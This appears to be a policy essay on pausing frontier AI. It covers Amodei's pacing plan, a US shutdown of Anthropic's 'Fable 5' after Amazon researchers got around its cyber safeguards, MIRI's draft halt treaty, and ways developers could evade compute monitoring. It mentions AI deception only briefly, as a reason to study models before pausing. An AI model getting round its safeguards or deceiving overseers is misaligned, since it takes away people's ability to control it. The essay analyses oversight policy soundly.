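A government that can stop a project later has less reason to forbid it now, so the ability to pause is worth having even if nobody uses it. But that ability may not last. Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A learning method that made training cheaper could bring AGI within reach of more groups than inspectors could visit. AI research is also speeding up. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, AI would make three years of ordinary progress in the time it took to pass a law, if that took 18 months. If each year brought a 20% chance (an invented figure) that a pause would stop being enforceable, a government that took three years to create the power would have only about an even chance (0.8³, or 51%) of being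 able to use it.

Pausing too early is also a waste. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause becomes more useful as AI improves, though it also becomes harder to enforce.

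A company can pause development without a law requiring it. Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma is that every company might prefer a general slowdown, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

### Five ways to slow down

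| Form | What would start it | Who decides | How it ends | Does it work on a route that needs little compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Tests find a dangerous ability or weak safeguards | The developer, or an agency that can test the model | The safeguards pass a new test | Yes, if someone tests the system before its developer publishes it |
| Blocking a training run | The model is becoming too capable for the developer's safeguards | An agency with technical staff | The developer meets stated safety and security conditions | Only if the agency hears of the run before it finishes |
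| A waiting period before a stronger model helps build the next | A developer finishes a significantly more capable model | The legislature sets the length, and an agency can extend it | Automatically, on a fixed day | Only for developers the agency knows about |
| Limits on chips | More compute is making AI dangerous faster than safeguards improve | Governments that control the supply of chips | Governments raise the limit | Hardly at all |
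| An international halt | The leading powers agree that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely | A council of those powers | Scientists broadly agree that it has become safe | Only through restrictions on research |

A release delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws a new model could exploit. However, it does not restrict the developer's internal use of the model, which is where automated AI research takes place.

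Blocking a training run would deal with that danger, but officials would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model. They could forecast its abilities from earlier models, then test unfinished versions at agreed points during training. If they stopped the run partway, someone would have to guard the partly trained weights.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because the developer can keep doing research with its older models in the meantime. If research runs at speed *r* with the old model and *s* with the new one, a wait of *w* days delays the developer by *w*(1 − *r*/*s*) days. A 90-day wait therefore delays the next model by 18 days if the new model makes research 25% faster, and by 67.5 days if it makes research four times as fast. The rule slows ordinary progress only slightly and a sudden acceleration much more, but it never adds more than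 90 days per model.

A developer could weaken this rule by improving a system in many small steps, none of which made it "significantly" better. Systems that learn continually would cause a similar problem even if no one tried to evade the law, because there would be no finished model from which to count the days. The law could instead require a wait whenever a system's abilities had grown by a set amount since its last assessment.

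### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. It has five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model before they trained it or used it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models. The government could block releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk.
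3. Every frontier company would admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures that each one required. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

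Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The limit is meant to give people time to study a new model before that model helps build another, and safety research would probably be exempt. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

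The plan uses capability thresholds rather than caps on compute, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece but one of the fuller summaries. Capability thresholds are more likely to keep working if the route to AGI changes, at least for the companies the plan covers. The plan would still miss a start-up that nobody considered close to the frontier.

Amodei has the US center, CAISSI, in mind to set the thresholds, but it could not do this job with its present budget. Blocking decisions would also need what Amodei calls a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgments (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

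Anthropic has started to apply parts of the plan to itself. It keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days, has postponed training its next model from November to at least January, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so the company can drop them. By the formula above, with research 25% faster, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back about three days. The six-week training delay is the larger setback in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

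Some critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of it but doubts that risk reports and tests will have much effect on a company determined to game them. He also points out that Amodei promises to stop if safe development proves impossible but doesn't explain how Anthropic would find that out. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban would avoid arguments about when to pause, but it would rule out building such systems even if someone later learned to make them safe.

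### The employees' letter

Preparing for a slowdown has wider support than starting one. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

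Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. People who disagree about whether that time has come can therefore sign the same letter. OpenAI endorsed it, saying the world might at some point need to pace AI development because progress had become so fast. Mowshowitz adds in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that without groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse means to do so.

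The request closely fits the case for option value, but it shares the main weakness of radical optionality. It doesn't specify what would justify using the tools it calls for. A government that accepts the request should link each power to signposts chosen in advance.

### Capture, competition and open weights

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would give authority to evaluators who belong to the same small community as Anthropic's founders. Much of the article relies on insinuations about private lives, but the risk is real because few people outside the industry can do these evaluations. A critic quoted there adds that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1% of the compute used in today's frontier training runs and a tenth of California's threshold.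 If that is correct, the law could reach well beyond the companies Amodei says it is for. The remedies are public funding for evaluators, multiple evaluators from different backgrounds, and coverage rules written by someone other than the regulated companies.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) makes a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why its chief executive should decide how fast everyone develops AI. An interested party can still be right, and Anthropic gave something up in the six-week delay. But Karpf's objection is a good reason to have a legislature write the law, since legislators can hear from people with no commercial stake in AI.

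Foreign competition is harder to address because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei would combine such a law with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centers, stronger security, and action against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. These measures could preserve an American lead for a while, but they would not help much against a method that needs few chips.

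How long a country can pause alone depends on how far behind other countries are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measured the gap in cyber capabilities, which have caused the most alarm this year. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) found a shorter gap on general benchmarks. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. A US regulator could stop Amazon from releasing a more dangerous successor to Ergo, but it has no authority over Kimi's developer.

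These figures compare public models, so a model that the government held back would probably stay ahead somewhat longer. Holding it back would also keep trailing developers from distilling its outputs. Even so, a unilateral delay of more than about six months may gain little. The government should decide beforehand how to use the time. For instance, it could give the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids early access to the model so that they can repair their software.

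Stopping the publication of model weights is legally difficult in the United States. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Nobody knows whether courts will treat weights as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Drafters could use as a model a 1965 Supreme Court ruling that allowed film censorship only if the censor decided quickly, went to court itself and carried the burden of proof.

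### The United States in 2026

The US government stopped a frontier model in 2026 without a law designed for that purpose. On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to build a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement, but Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticized it for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

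Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

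Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. One security executive said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The government disclosed no specific threat. An anonymous White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

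Access returned on July 1, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other companies could not use them to learn what the government would expect.

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval in late June, and OpenAI limited its initial release at the government's request. By October, the administration had still not published the framework. In the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether a company that joined could still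 share models with foreign governments, sharing that Britain's AI Security Institute relies on. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

The six signatories of the September 29 White House accord promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that nobody can enforce it in court.

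The June order took two models offline within hours, so the government already has a crude way to stop a product that an American company runs on its own servers. But export controls were poorly suited to the danger. They interrupted use by American customers, whom the order did not cover, and would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using the models for research. They would also have been useless if Anthropic had already published the weights. The episode may also have made companies less willing to share test results, since another company's test led to the shutdown.

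The Atlantic Council wants the administration to set out a public process immediately and Congress to then make it permanent by statute. This sequence is sensible because a new administration could reverse an executive measure as quickly as this one made it.

### Would a prepared government pause too readily?

People who distrust the state object that an office with the staff and authority to stop AI projects will look for projects to stop, and that a president could use it to reward friends. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. He complains that the plan includes a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

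Winter and Bullock mainly reply with their earlier point that governments will intervene anyway, and will do so clumsily if they are unprepared. The events of June support them. The administration used an old law to shut down Fable 5 and needed no new agency to do it. Better preparation might have produced a narrower order, such as one requiring Anthropic to repair the safeguard within a week.

But capacity did not guarantee restraint either. The government's own experts had tested Anthropic's models days before the order, and their findings seem to have had little effect. Winter and Bullock also want elected politicians to stay in charge of how agencies use delegated powers, but elected politicians were in charge in June, and that was part of the problem.

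Testers and reporting duties give officials better information but can't shut down a company. A power to block training can, so the argument that preparation places only negligible burdens on developers does not extend to it. A legislature can reasonably set up testing and reporting immediately and attach much stricter conditions to a power to block training.

A pause could also concentrate power, because it might bind everyone except the government. Winter and Bullock discuss the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the United States to prohibit private work on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on a state project instead. If the state were the only builder of superintelligence, it would have fewer rivals at home and little reason to end the prohibition. Any law that lets officials stop private projects should apply the same tests to military and intelligence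 projects, and the inspectors should not report to the people running those projects.

### Safeguards

The table compares possible safeguards with the June order.

| Safeguard | What a statute could require | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Evidence of a listed ability, such as breaking into defended networks without human help | No public criteria |
| Written findings | Technical staff state what they found and may record disagreement | No published findings |
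| Expiry | The order ends after 30 days unless officials present new evidence | Access returned after 19 days, through private negotiation |
| Court review | A judge with a security clearance hears the case within a week, and the government has to prove it | Export law exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review |
| Reports to the legislature | A confidential report within three days and a public summary within a month | No public explanation in the Federal Register |
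| Equal treatment | The order covers every system with the same ability, including the government's | Anthropic said other public models had the same ability |

Some of these safeguards slow the government down, which matters if a system is spreading through the internet. The law could let a named official order a 72-hour stop on preliminary evidence, then require a court's approval for anything longer. It could also protect developers from being penalized for promptly reporting a danger, so that fear of losing a product does not deter them from reporting.

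A list of abilities will eventually leave something out, so an agency should be able to add to it, subject to a vote in the legislature within a few months. The trigger should be based on ability and should not mention compute. In the drill's first surprise, officials could only ask the start-up to hold back its code. An ability-based trigger would have let them order a short stop before publication, if someone had told them in time.

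Signs of misuse include officials renewing an order without new evidence, directing several orders in a row at one company, or exempting a government project with the same abilities. The opposite problem is officials failing to make any decision when a developer meets the trigger. An inspector general could check for both problems every year, and the power could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it.

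### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for an international halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. They think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify the halt.

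The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other states. The rules for training depend on compute:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The ban would cover new models comparable to DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and is already modest by today's standards, but people could keep using existing AI. Because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, the agreement would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a project themselves.

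The proposal requires global participation because a partial halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than they see on the present course. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

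### What inspectors could and couldn't see

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the facility. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might report whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

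That distinction has become harder to draw. Reinforcement learning spends much of its computation generating attempts at tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. A developer could also use approved models to produce training data for a forbidden one, or combine thousands of them into a more capable group.

Small clusters are another gap. Sixteen chips, each running at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Twenty-four such clusters, with about $12 million worth of chips, could together reach 10²⁴ in a month if the connections between them were fast enough. Real chips run below full speed, so these runs would actually take two or three times as long, but a determined company could afford enough extra chips to compensate.

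A change in the route to AGI could make the compute limits ineffective. Even a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use only about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in the two weeks that Byrnes thinks training a brain-like system might take, about an eighth of the amount that would need approval. Ordinary algorithmic progress would also weaken the limits, but more slowly. If algorithms improve at the rate estimated earlier, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit five years from now would match a run above California's threshold today.

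Only the restrictions on research address these cases, and inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. These might work on a few hundred leading researchers but would not work well on Byrnes's tens of thousands of groups, and they would put much ordinary science under suspicion. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that changes in development methods could make the agreement less effective. A chip-based halt would therefore be most useful while the current approach leads, and the option could also expire if another approach overtakes it.

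### Talks between governments

China and the United States both rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". But later that month, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

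Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

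A hotline lets one government tell another that an accident is not an attack, which is what the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise needed to know. It works whatever kind of AI caused the accident. It does not let either side check what the other is training, so it could support a halt but not replace verification.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). These principles do not depend on compute, so they would still make sense if the route to AGI changed. As announced, however, the compact includes no limit on training and no system of inspection.

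The Compact could still make a later halt easier if its members agreed on what counts as an incident and required developers to report dangerous abilities in the same form everywhere. Governments could also begin counting large clusters of chips now, without agreeing to limit them, so that they don't have to find the chips first if they later want a halt.
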